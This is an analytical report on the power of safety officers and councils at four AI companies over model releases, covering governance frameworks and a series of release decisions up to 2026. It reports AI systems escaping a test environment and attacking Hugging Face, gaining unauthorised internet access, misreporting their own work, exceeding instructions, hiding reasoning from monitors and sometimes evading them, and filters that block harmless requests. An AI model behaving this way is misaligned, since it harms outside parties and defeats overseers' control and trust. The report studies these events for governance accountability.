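Google's Frontier Safety Framework gives the councils a more definite role. It defines *critical capability levels*, at which a model could do severe harm without extra safeguards, and sets earlier warning points. Under the February 2025 version, when a model reached a warning point, staff had to prepare a plan. Bodies such as the two DeepMind councils and a Google-wide Trust and Compliance Council then had to review and approve it. If a model had reached a critical level, staff also had to write a *safety case*, an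 argument that the safeguards reduced the risk enough. Google could not make the model generally available until the appropriate body accepted it.

This is a real approval right, because the model has to wait for it. But the words "such as" leave Google free to choose the body. The choice could matter because Legg's council might reject a safety case that a compliance council, with less knowledge of the technology, would accept. The framework also does not specify how the councils vote or what happens when they disagree. Google revised it in September 2025, and the division of work between the councils may have changed.

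The councils seem to get fairly independent information. According to Google's technical reports on its Gemini models, people outside the development team run a separate set of tests and report the results to the Responsibility and Safety Council. They keep the test questions from the developers, who could otherwise train the model to pass. This is better protection than Microsoft described for Copilot Cowork, although Microsoft also has independent testers for its riskiest products.

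### The four companies on the six tests

The entries below show the companies' published arrangements for frontier models. Those for Google describe 2025, and "not in framework" means the company's frontier safety framework does not settle the point.

| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft | Google (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision right | Altman decides after SAG advises; SSC can halt a release | Chief executive and RSO decide jointly on Risk Reports; RSO approves relevant models | Unnamed executives or their delegates decide; Crampton reviews changes to the rules | A council must accept the safety case |
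| Budget and staff | Pledge of 20% of compute in 2023, reportedly not kept | RSO oversees "sufficient" resources; no amount set | More than 400 staff at the end of 2023, many part-time; budget not in framework | Not in framework |
| Reporting line | Head of safety reports to the vice president of research and safety | RSO shares decisions with the chief executive; board gets quarterly updates | Crampton's superior not in framework; council led by the president and the technology chief | Council chair works for the head of Google DeepMind |
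| Access to information | SAG sees test results and can ask for more; SSC depends on management | RSO sees full Risk Reports and employees' criticism | Executives see ratings before and after safeguards | Council sees tests run outside the development team |
| Protection from removal | Altman appoints SAG for one-year terms; head of preparedness was at-will | Not in framework; both known RSOs were co-founders | General ban on retaliation; nothing specific to the officer | Not in framework |
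| Independence from commercial targets | Staff own shares; whether reviews reward launches is not disclosed | Kaplan also helps build the models and owns a stake | Leaders of the council also run parts of the business | Chairs are also executives of the division |

Only Anthropic requires approval from a designated safety officer. OpenAI also leaves the decision to one person, its chief executive. Google requires approval from a council, and Microsoft requires it from a few executives, who might not include anyone whose main job is safety.

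Suppose a specialist at each company becomes convinced, a week before release, that a new model's safeguards are too weak to stop a terrorist. At OpenAI she has to persuade SAG, which then has to persuade Altman. If he accepts the risk, only the board or its committee can stop the release, and only if they learn of the dispute. At Anthropic she has to persuade the RSO, who can withhold his approval. At Google she needs the council to reject the safety case. At Microsoft she can try to keep anyone from writing the recommendation, or she can appeal to the executives who receive it. None of the four companies' frontier frameworks gives her a veto.

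A chief executive can replace one inconvenient officer more discreetly than a whole council, and several members are less likely to share a blind spot. But a council can also make it easy for everyone to go along. Each member may assume that someone else has read the technical appendix, and if the model later does harm, no single member has to explain why she approved it. Anthropic's RSO can't leave that explanation to others, at least as long as the company makes public who he is.

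The chief executive's power to override an objection is clearest at OpenAI, where Altman makes the decision. It is less clear at Anthropic, whose policy does not settle what happens if Amodei and the RSO disagree. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Pichai have no stated role in their companies' frontier frameworks, but they may still be able to intervene, because the people who decide ultimately work for them. Neither framework specifies whether the chief executive may reverse a refusal or whether the board would hear about it if he did. Of the four companies, only OpenAI has publicly given a board committee the express power to halt a release over the chief executive's objection.

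The posts at Microsoft and Google may have more power in routine work than the table suggests. A product team at Microsoft loses little by postponing a feature for a month, so Crampton's reviewers can win many small arguments without a formal veto. Across 450 cases a year, those wins could protect more people than one prominent refusal. We still can't infer much from them about whether anyone would stop a flagship model, which could cost the company billions of dollars in sales if a competitor released a similar one first.

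Budgets are the weakest part of the record. None of the four frameworks guarantees the safety staff a budget, a headcount or a share of the computing power. OpenAI once made a precise promise and reportedly broke it, which may have discouraged the others from making one. Microsoft's figures would be much more useful if they included the number of people who handle the sensitive use cases. If 20 reviewers shared 450 cases a year, each would get one about every two weeks and have time to question the product team's tests, but five reviewers would each get almost two a week and mostly have to trust what the product team had written.

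## Decisions to delay, stop or release AI models

An officer's written powers matter most when using them would mean missing a launch date or abandoning an expensive training run. About a dozen such decisions at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google are on the public record. They fall into four groups: the company stopped on the officer's or committee's judgement, management accepted a recommendation from safety staff, management overruled or bypassed safety staff, or outsiders cannot tell what part the officer, committee or safety staff played. A case belongs in the first group only if there is evidence that the officer or committee made the decision.

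### Reviews that failed to hold up a launch

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve major uses of OpenAI's models in Microsoft's products. In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India before the board had reviewed it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the New York Times in 2024. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of the model and said that the board had given its approval only afterwards.

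Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI's directors learned of the skipped review when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway. The safety board could not use its right of approval because nobody had told it that a decision needed its approval.

Google has been both cautious and hasty about releasing chatbots under the same AI Principles. The Wall Street Journal reported that before ChatGPT existed, Google executives refused to let engineers show the public a chatbot they had built, saying at least once that it fell short of the company's standards for safety and fairness. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared, Google was about to release its own chatbot, Bard. The New York Times and Bloomberg reported that reviewers on Jen Gennai's Responsible Innovation team thought Bard was not ready, and that Gennai changed their assessment before it went to senior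 executives. She replied that she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added further risks, and that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to decide whether to go ahead. The executives approved a limited launch.

If the reports are right, the responsibility executive herself softened the objection. She may have had good reasons, since executives who find one warning exaggerated can take the next less seriously. But the case shows that even when a company has a responsibility executive, a review process and written principles, the reviewers' objection may not reach the people who decide in its original form. It also suggests that competition made more difference than the rules, which had not changed.

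OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, went through the company's safety tests. Employees told the Washington Post that OpenAI had squeezed the tests into about a week to meet the launch date, and had sent out invitations to the launch party before anyone knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. There is no public account of whether Aleksander Madry, then head of preparedness, asked for more time. The early invitations are more worrying than the short tests, which can be adequate if a model is only slightly more capable than the last one. A reviewer who found a problem would have had to ask OpenAI to cancel a launch it had already invited people to celebrate.

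### Anthropic's safeguards and limits

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. It made the model harder to steal and added filters to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's tests could not rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need these safeguards, though the company had not concluded that it was. Under the policy then in force, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, made this decision together. Kaplan explained the reasoning to TIME magazine, which makes this the best-documented case of an officer's judgement affecting a release.

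It did not stop the release, however. Anthropic had prepared the safeguards in advance and launched the model on the day it announced them. The filters later caused problems by blocking harmless requests, which Dario Amodei discussed in a reply to Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode. Mowshowitz reprinted the reply on his site, thezvi. Amodei says that the filters must block many harmless requests to miss very few dangerous ones, that biologists joke about how restrictive they are, and that competitors sometimes advertise their own models as more permissive. He trained as a biologist and says he finds this particularly frustrating, but that Anthropic will continue using the filters.

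In the same reply, Amodei describes a decision that involved a larger sacrifice. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models, which are unusually good at finding security flaws, in February 2026. It first offered them only to a limited set of partners, who used them to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. It made them generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei thinks this delay "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He doesn't estimate the loss in dollars, and he was defending his company against a critic who had listed nine of its failings.

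Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions on Amodei's list cost Anthropic a good deal, but believes that other considerations forced several of them. He does not say which. A shortage of computing power, for example, would also be a reason to limit the number of customers. Amodei does not mention the RSO in connection with Mythos. Kaplan may have insisted on the limits, or everyone involved may have agreed from the start.

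In the third Anthropic case, in July 2026, the company halted cyber evaluations after learning that its models had broken into the systems of real organizations during tests that staff had set up wrongly. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the faulty setup and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Calvin says the company later walked back that claim. Public reports attribute the halt to the company as a whole, so it is unclear whether the RSO ordered it, recommended it or heard about it afterwards.

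### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's most serious failure began with a decision to run tests. In July 2026, agents running on its experimental models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and for weeks ignored or missed signs that the agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. No court has tested these allegations. If they are even roughly right, the safety staff lacked the information to stop the tests in time, whatever authority they had.

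After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* describes the pause more broadly, as covering much of the company's model development. OpenAI used the time to isolate its systems better, expand monitoring and raise the standards of behavior that a model must meet during training. It delayed larger reinforcement learning runs for longer, restarting the biggest on August 28, and on September 1 it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

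OpenAI also slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra, which had played no part in the attack, because tests suggested that it might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. No OpenAI model had reached that level before. The framework required safeguards during development, so any work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements had to stop until it did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A new version also had to pass alignment tests before employees could use it as a coding agent.

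The Next Web points out that OpenAI never said who decided to slow Astra. The company had reorganized its preparedness team days earlier. Mia Glaese and Saachi Jain, the executives in charge of safety, explained the decision to reporters on September 1, but they may not have made it.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating that day and released Astra two days later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that selected organizations would get it first and paying customers in the following days, while a small group of trusted testers would have the strongest cyber capabilities. OpenAI's case for the release rested on two kinds of protection:

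- *Training.* On a set of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, Sol tried to break into forbidden systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none.
- *Monitoring.* Other software reads Astra's written reasoning and its actions, and can stop a task that looks unauthorized. OpenAI says this takes a significant amount of computing power.

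Astra is also harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI says that these results come mostly from tests that instructed the model to hide, and that Astra breaks security rules less often than Sol. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that finding no failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

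A cautious member of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) could reasonably have asked for another month on these grounds, and a colleague could reasonably have answered that customers would be safer with Astra than with Sol. OpenAI has not published any record of such a discussion. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) reportedly cleared the release, but OpenAI's two statements justifying it, *Path to Astra* and the *Safety overview*, mention neither the SSC nor SAG. Without a first-hand account, the clearance shows at most that the committee did not object. It doesn't show whether the directors examined the monitoring results or asked for any of the safeguards.

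The next stop came less than three weeks later. On September 20 a model in training used a fault in OpenAI's network settings to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's November statement. In November OpenAI also introduced Control Room, a system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works without the research team's cooperation. Control Room could give a safety officer practical power to stop a model if she is allowed to give the order, but the published descriptions don't specify who is.

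### GPT-6.1 Astra and other products held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and build it into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. On September 28 it confirmed that it would not do so (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Wall Street Journal first reported the story.

GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely than the older model to give up on difficult tasks, but it was more deceptive in internal tests. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) reports that it sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done and went beyond its instructions without checking back. Both faults matter more in an agent than in a chatbot. A user who asks an agent to tidy a folder may not notice that it has deleted a second folder, particularly if its report leaves that out.

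Jain said publicly that there was a trade-off and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, researchers had flagged the behavior during testing. Safety staff probably advised against the release, and Altman probably agreed, since he makes the final decision under the framework. But no public document records the advice, and Jain may have been presenting a decision that product managers also wanted, because a model that misreports its own work is a bad product as well as a risk.

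The loss to OpenAI is hard to estimate. It gave up an October launch and announced this the day before its annual developer conference, which was awkward timing because it had less to show there. But Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* noted that GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, two more GPT-6 models had come out the week before, and a spokesperson had promised further models soon. In November OpenAI described GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of "holding back models" when it needs more time, which suggests that it might still release a corrected version.

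Six months earlier OpenAI had indefinitely postponed an erotic mode for ChatGPT. *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (The Daily Perspective, 2026) reports that staff objected, that the age-checking software made too many mistakes, and that advisers warned the feature could become a "suicide coach". It also reports that investors had doubts and that OpenAI was turning away from risky consumer products, so the postponement reveals little about the safety staff's power. The Daily Perspective has since closed, which makes its article weaker evidence than the reports on GPT-6.1 Astra.

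No public case from 2025 or 2026 clearly shows a safety officer or council holding back a frontier model at Google or Microsoft. The nearest Microsoft case is Recall, a Windows feature that saves images of the user's screen. Microsoft postponed it in June 2024 after outside security researchers showed how easily an intruder could read the images. Natasha Crampton's reviewers may have raised the same problem earlier, but Microsoft changed course only after it had announced the feature and set a release date.

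### The cases in four groups

| Group | Decision | Trigger | Who decided | Cost | How the public knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped on the officer's judgement | None documented | | | | |
| Recommendation accepted | Safeguards for Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Tests could not rule out a weapons risk | Chief executive and RSO | Blocked harmless requests | Company statement; RSO's interview |
| Recommendation accepted | ChatGPT adult mode postponed, 2026 | Staff and adviser warnings; age-check errors | Not disclosed | A planned feature | Press reports |
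| Recommendation accepted (probably) | GPT-6.1 Astra held back, 2026 | Deception and overreach in tests | Not disclosed | October launch | Press, then the company |
| Overruled or bypassed | GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Microsoft began before the review | Microsoft | None; the test went ahead | Former employee |
| Overruled or bypassed | Bard launch, 2023 | Reviewers' objections | Senior executives | None; limited launch went ahead | Employees |
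| Role not shown | Google's early chatbot, before 2022 | Safety and fairness standards | Executives | Possibly a lead over ChatGPT | Press reports |
| Role not shown | GPT-4o launch, 2024 | Fixed launch date | OpenAI's leaders | None; launched on time | Employees |
| Role not shown | Recall postponed, 2024 | Outside researchers' findings | Microsoft | Months of delay | Company statement |
| Role not shown | Mythos limited to partners, 2026 | Cyber capabilities | Not disclosed | About four months of general sales | Chief executive |
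| Role not shown | Anthropic's halt to cyber evaluations, 2026 | Break-ins during tests | Not disclosed | Interrupted testing | Company statement |
| Role not shown | OpenAI's August pause, 2026 | Hugging Face attack | Not disclosed | Two weeks, longer for large runs | Company statement |
| Role not shown | GPT-6 Astra slowed, then released, 2026 | Possible Critical rating | Altman, under the framework; SSC reportedly cleared it | Several weeks; more monitoring | Company statements |
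| Role not shown | OpenAI's September pause, 2026 | Escape from network limits | Not disclosed | 11 days | Company statement |

Some of these placements are debatable. The RSO did more than recommend the safeguards for Claude Opus 4, because the policy gave him an equal share in the decision. The GPT-4o review could also count as bypassed if a week was too short to find anything. Neither case would belong in the first group, which requires evidence that an officer stopped a launch or training run on their own authority.

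### Powerful officers or frightened managers

The stops in 2026 may show that safety officers have real power. If so, some stops should come when there has been no recent incident, and at least a few should be made against the wishes of a senior manager. It is also possible that top management acted because of incidents and would have done the same without a safety officer. In that case, the stops should come soon after an embarrassing incident and end when the company has fixed that particular fault.

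Anthropic's halt in July and OpenAI's pauses in August and September fit the second reading well. A chief executive hardly needs a specialist's advice to switch off software that has just attacked another company. OpenAI also resumed most of its work within weeks, after tightening its network and monitoring. Safety staff may still have strongly influenced how much work to pause and the conditions for restarting, which are technical questions that a manager can't answer alone.

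The safeguards for Claude Opus 4 and the limits on Mythos fit the second reading less well, because Anthropic acted on what its models might do, before they had caused any publicly known harm. Somebody had to design the tests and report results that would be expensive to act on. But Amodei has argued for years that Anthropic should lead the industry by example, so he may have needed little persuasion. These cases show that the company was willing to accept the expense of caution, but they don't show how much of that was due to the officer's influence rather than the chief executive's convictions. Selection causes the same problem in the studies of CSOs.

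Astra's slowdown suggests that officers can affect a decision long after leaving the role, by helping to write a rule that is awkward to abandon. Neither reading quite covers this. OpenAI defined a Critical level for cyberattacks in its first framework, in December 2023, and revised it in 2025, before anyone knew which model would reach it or what consequences a delay would have. By August 2026 everyone who had served as head of preparedness had moved to other work, but the threshold remained, and OpenAI would have had to break or rewrite a public policy to ignore it. However, the rule may have had force only because the Hugging Face attack had just made everyone nervous.

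The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that these officers have influence, because test results triggered it and the head of safety defended it in her own words, but its timing weakens that evidence. OpenAI announced the decision eight days after a model had escaped its network limits, probably while the training pause was still in force, and in the same month that Altman endorsed a slower pace of development. Releasing a more deceptive model that week would have been reckless even for a company that cared only about its reputation. The same decision in a month without a scandal would be much stronger evidence of Jain's authority.

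The cost of a delay also matters. OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year in August, according to The Next Web. If a new model would increase that by 10%, releasing it two weeks late would cost about $150 million, or less than 0.4% of a year's revenue. A manager may accept a delay of this size just to avoid an argument. The loss could be far larger if customers moved to a competitor and stayed there, but none of OpenAI's pauses in 2026 is known to have had that effect. Google's early chatbot may be the only case here in which a company lost its lead through caution, and Google was much less cautious with its next one.

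On balance, the record suggests that safety staff can influence a release through tests and thresholds, mostly when the chief executive already has a reason to listen. There is no public case of an officer prevailing over a chief executive determined to launch.

### Disputes that leave no public record

Some releases may have been delayed over safety concerns without the public knowing. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's SSC, told the Associated Press that his committee can request that OpenAI delay a release until certain safeguards are in place. He declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). If Kolter had forced Altman to postpone a model by a month, OpenAI could have announced a slightly later date and nobody outside would have known. An officer's influence is even harder to detect when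 they persuade engineers to fix a fault early enough to avoid a delay.

Secrecy also hides cases in which officers were overruled. The public learned about the Indian test, Bard and GPT-4o because current or former employees spoke to reporters, which most people who are overruled at work do not do. The public record therefore consists largely of cautious decisions that companies announced and hasty ones that someone leaked. The proportions of each are not a reliable estimate of how often officers get their way.

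California's lawsuit against OpenAI may produce better records. Attorney General Rob Bonta blames the Hugging Face attack on an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). To prove this, his lawyers will want to know who warned whom, and when. They say OpenAI has so far answered their subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI replies that it has published a technical report and an independent one, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has found, according to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. If the court orders disclosure, the records could show whether anyone responsible for safety objected to the tests before July, though a settlement might keep that private.

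OpenAI is also changing what it requires before training continues. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which the company published on the day it confirmed the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. At present a worried employee has to persuade someone to stop a run, but under such a rule the researchers would have to show that it was safe to continue, much as a medicines factory must satisfy its qualified person. The rule would also create a dated document for every run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and has not settled the framework, so it is too early to know who would have the right to reject one.

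In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and promised them access to unreleased models, internal documents and engineers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Apollo will test whether models could secretly work against their developers. An evaluator working alongside the engineers might well notice a pause that OpenAI had not announced. But the published assignments cover the models and their safeguards, and none includes recording who approved a launch or who argued against it.

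## Concessions by AI companies and the part their officers played

Employees, reporters, legislators and regulators also make demands of AI companies, and sometimes they get part of what they want. Six well-known cases date from 2018 to 2026. If responsibility executives influence such outcomes, some of them should appear in accounts of these cases, for example arguing for the demand inside the company or working out the settlement.

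### Google and Project Maven

In September 2017 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI to analyze drone footage for Project Maven. According to Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018), the contract was part of a push by Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, to sell more to the government. Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed the contract in March 2018. About 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest to Sundar Pichai (Castelino, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, 2018). The Intercept (2018) also reported that nearly a dozen employees resigned and that more than 700 academics wanted Google to end the contract.

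Greene first offered a smaller concession, telling staff in April that Google was drafting ethical principles and would take on no more work of this kind without them, according to a Defense One article that Fortune (2018) summarized. The protest continued, and on June 1 she announced that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019, so the Pentagon kept the service for another nine months. At that point Google had not promised to refuse other military work, though the principles it published later that month ruled out weapons.

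Greene explained Google's decision not to renew the Pentagon contract by saying that the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to a Gizmodo report quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). Wakabayashi and Shane likewise wrote in the New York Times article *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (2018) that Google hoped to prevent a rebellion.

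The executive who announced Google's withdrawal ran the business that lost the contract. None of these accounts credits a responsibility executive with the decision, and Google did not describe its three-level review of AI projects until that December. The protest may have helped to create the reviewers' jobs. McDonnell and her co-authors found that board committees also followed protests.

### OpenAI's exit contracts

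In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign agreements never to disparage the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. For some, the shares were worth millions of dollars.

OpenAI conceded within about a week. Sam Altman apologized on the Saturday after the report. The following Wednesday, he answered employees' questions with Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). On Thursday, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from their non-disparagement agreements, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It kept the agreements that bound both sides, according to a company statement quoted by Quartz.

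OpenAI gave up little by dropping its threat to take back vested shares, since it said it had never taken back anyone's. Keeping the threat would also have been hard to defend. Windows Central noted that the exit documents Vox had seen carried Altman's and Kwon's signatures, which made it awkward to claim that top management had been unaware of the problem.

No safety officer appears in these reports, and the head of preparedness was not responsible for employment contracts. Still, the change probably helped outside scrutiny more than one would expect from how little the company gave up, because much of what the public knows about bypassed safety reviews comes from former employees.

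### The late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google opened an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to everyone on March 25, 2025, without publishing anything about its safety tests. In the company's first explanation, its head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no model card, the document that normally summarizes such tests, because the release was experimental. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, includes this explanation in its timeline *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*.

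Fortune (2025) reported in April that critics thought this broke promises Google had made at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google then published a brief model card. According to a second Fortune article (2025), Google appeared to provide a longer report in late June, months after releasing the full model.

In an open letter to Demis Hassabis on August 29, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its international commitments. PauseAI's British branch had organized the letter. The parliamentarians wanted Google to define clearly when it regards a model as deployed and to set a timetable for publishing safety reports. A spokesperson agreed to neither request, but told TIME that the company was fulfilling its public commitments and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5.

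The letter cannot have caused the longer report, which had come out two months earlier. The criticism in April might have, or Google may have finished the report on its own schedule. The pressure was also divided among several companies, because others were doing much the same. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as brief, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model.

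Of all the cases, this one falls most clearly within a safety officer's job. Yet a product manager and an unnamed spokesperson spoke for Google, and the published accounts do not mention either of DeepMind's councils. A council may have pressed for the longer report in private. But if the rules on deployment do not cover "experimental" releases, even a council with a right of approval has nothing to approve until the release loses that label.

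### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On August 6, 2025, The Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing vast numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft announced a review on August 15. On September 25 it cut off some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services, reversing its position of a few months before, according to *Microsoft revokes Israeli military access to technology used to surveil Palestinians*, published by the Quaker peace organization AFSC.

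Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, explained the decision to employees. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, he wrote that the company did not look at the customer's data because it had promised customers privacy. It examined its own accounts, internal documents and messages, and found evidence for parts of The Guardian's story, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands. Smith thanked the newspaper because its sources knew things that Microsoft could not find out.

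His thanks suggest a limit on every officer in such a position. Even with a veto over every contract, Natasha Crampton might not have known what was in the files. A customer who rents more storage may also never trigger a review by her office.

Microsoft continued its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity. Human Rights Watch (2025) and other groups had asked it to go further and suspend all business that contributed to serious abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies. They published their letter two weeks after Smith's announcement.

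The effect on the surveillance may have been small. According to a Guardian article reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the unit seems to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not answer the newspaper or acknowledge a request from the digital rights group EFF, which called Microsoft's decision a positive step.

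Of the people in these cases, Smith comes closest to being a responsibility executive who granted a demand, because he jointly leads Microsoft's Responsible AI Council. But he is also the company's president, and he could have made the same decision without the council. He did not mention Crampton in his message, but he acknowledged that many employees cared about the subject, which he had discussed at a recent staff meeting.

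### "Pacing the Frontier" and the September pledges

On July 28, 2026, less than two weeks after the public learned of the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). A copy of the signatory list made that day has 1,134 names, including 533 employees of Anthropic, 330 of OpenAI and 191 of Google (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The total soon passed 1,200. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies, according to thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

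Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety both signed it. This is a rare case in which a responsibility executive clearly took part in a campaign, but as one of the people making the demand. The signatories also addressed the government, not their employers, so a company could endorse all of it without changing anything.

Anthropic came under more direct pressure in September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned, warning that the industry was gambling with people's lives, and one of the company's safety leads put the chance that AI would kill everyone at more than 10%. Amodei published an essay on September 12. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) argues that the essay repeated Coxon's diagnosis point by point but did not commit Anthropic to slowing down alone.

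Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave the growing speed of AI progress and the Hugging Face attack as two other reasons for acting. He promised that Anthropic would admit *embedded evaluators*, outside specialists who work inside the company with much the same access as employees. They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Anthropic could remove sensitive information from their findings but could not suppress a finding for being unfavorable. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported that Altman promised the same level of access at OpenAI.

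The pledges do not fit the definition of a concession well. The employees' statement did not ask the companies for embedded evaluators, and Coxon wanted something much more demanding. Amodei may have offered outside scrutiny because he believed in it, because it was the part of the demand that was easiest to grant, or both. His essay is poor evidence of his motive, since a chief executive has little reason to write that his staff forced him to make the pledges.

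### What the evaluators received

In October Anthropic gave six employees of the nonprofit METR office space, company computers and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the company cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly challenge any redaction. METR cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Other evaluators get less favorable terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the biological and chemical weapons part of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

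Reuters also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had at first sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, so these terms took some bargaining. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm that already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this choice with an open letter in which evaluators argued that nobody should assess a developer they have other significant business with.

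OpenAI's agreements of November 16 with four evaluators are much narrower than Altman's pledge. Six people from Apollo Research will work inside the company for four months, but OpenAI chooses which employees they may speak to. If one of those employees tells Apollo that a manager ignored a warning, Apollo may publish the claim only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the claim, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. Another evaluator, Transluce, has six weeks and may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

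thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the access is nothing like an employee's. None of the four will check the thing Amodei put first, whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes similar criticisms, though its parent organization is suing OpenAI. In OpenAI's defense, nobody had settled what embedded evaluators should be allowed to see, and it described these agreements as a first phase. It had also already let one METR employee and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research spend three weeks attacking its internal monitoring. They found several new weaknesses, which METR published in October.

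ITPro reported that OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord of September 29. The accord is voluntary and calls for work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). By citing it, OpenAI in effect held itself to a weaker promise than employee-level access, and one far easier to satisfy.

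The best-documented internal advocate for the stronger promise was a researcher, Mikita Balesni. He says that in his last week at OpenAI he saw evaluators negotiating for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why, when Altman had already promised them much more, and that nobody had a good answer. OpenAI dismissed him and two others in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Balesni and one of the others, Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

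Whether Balesni or OpenAI is right, the evaluators lost people inside the company who wanted them to see more. If Balesni is right, the episode also shows how vulnerable such advocates are without rank or protection from removal.

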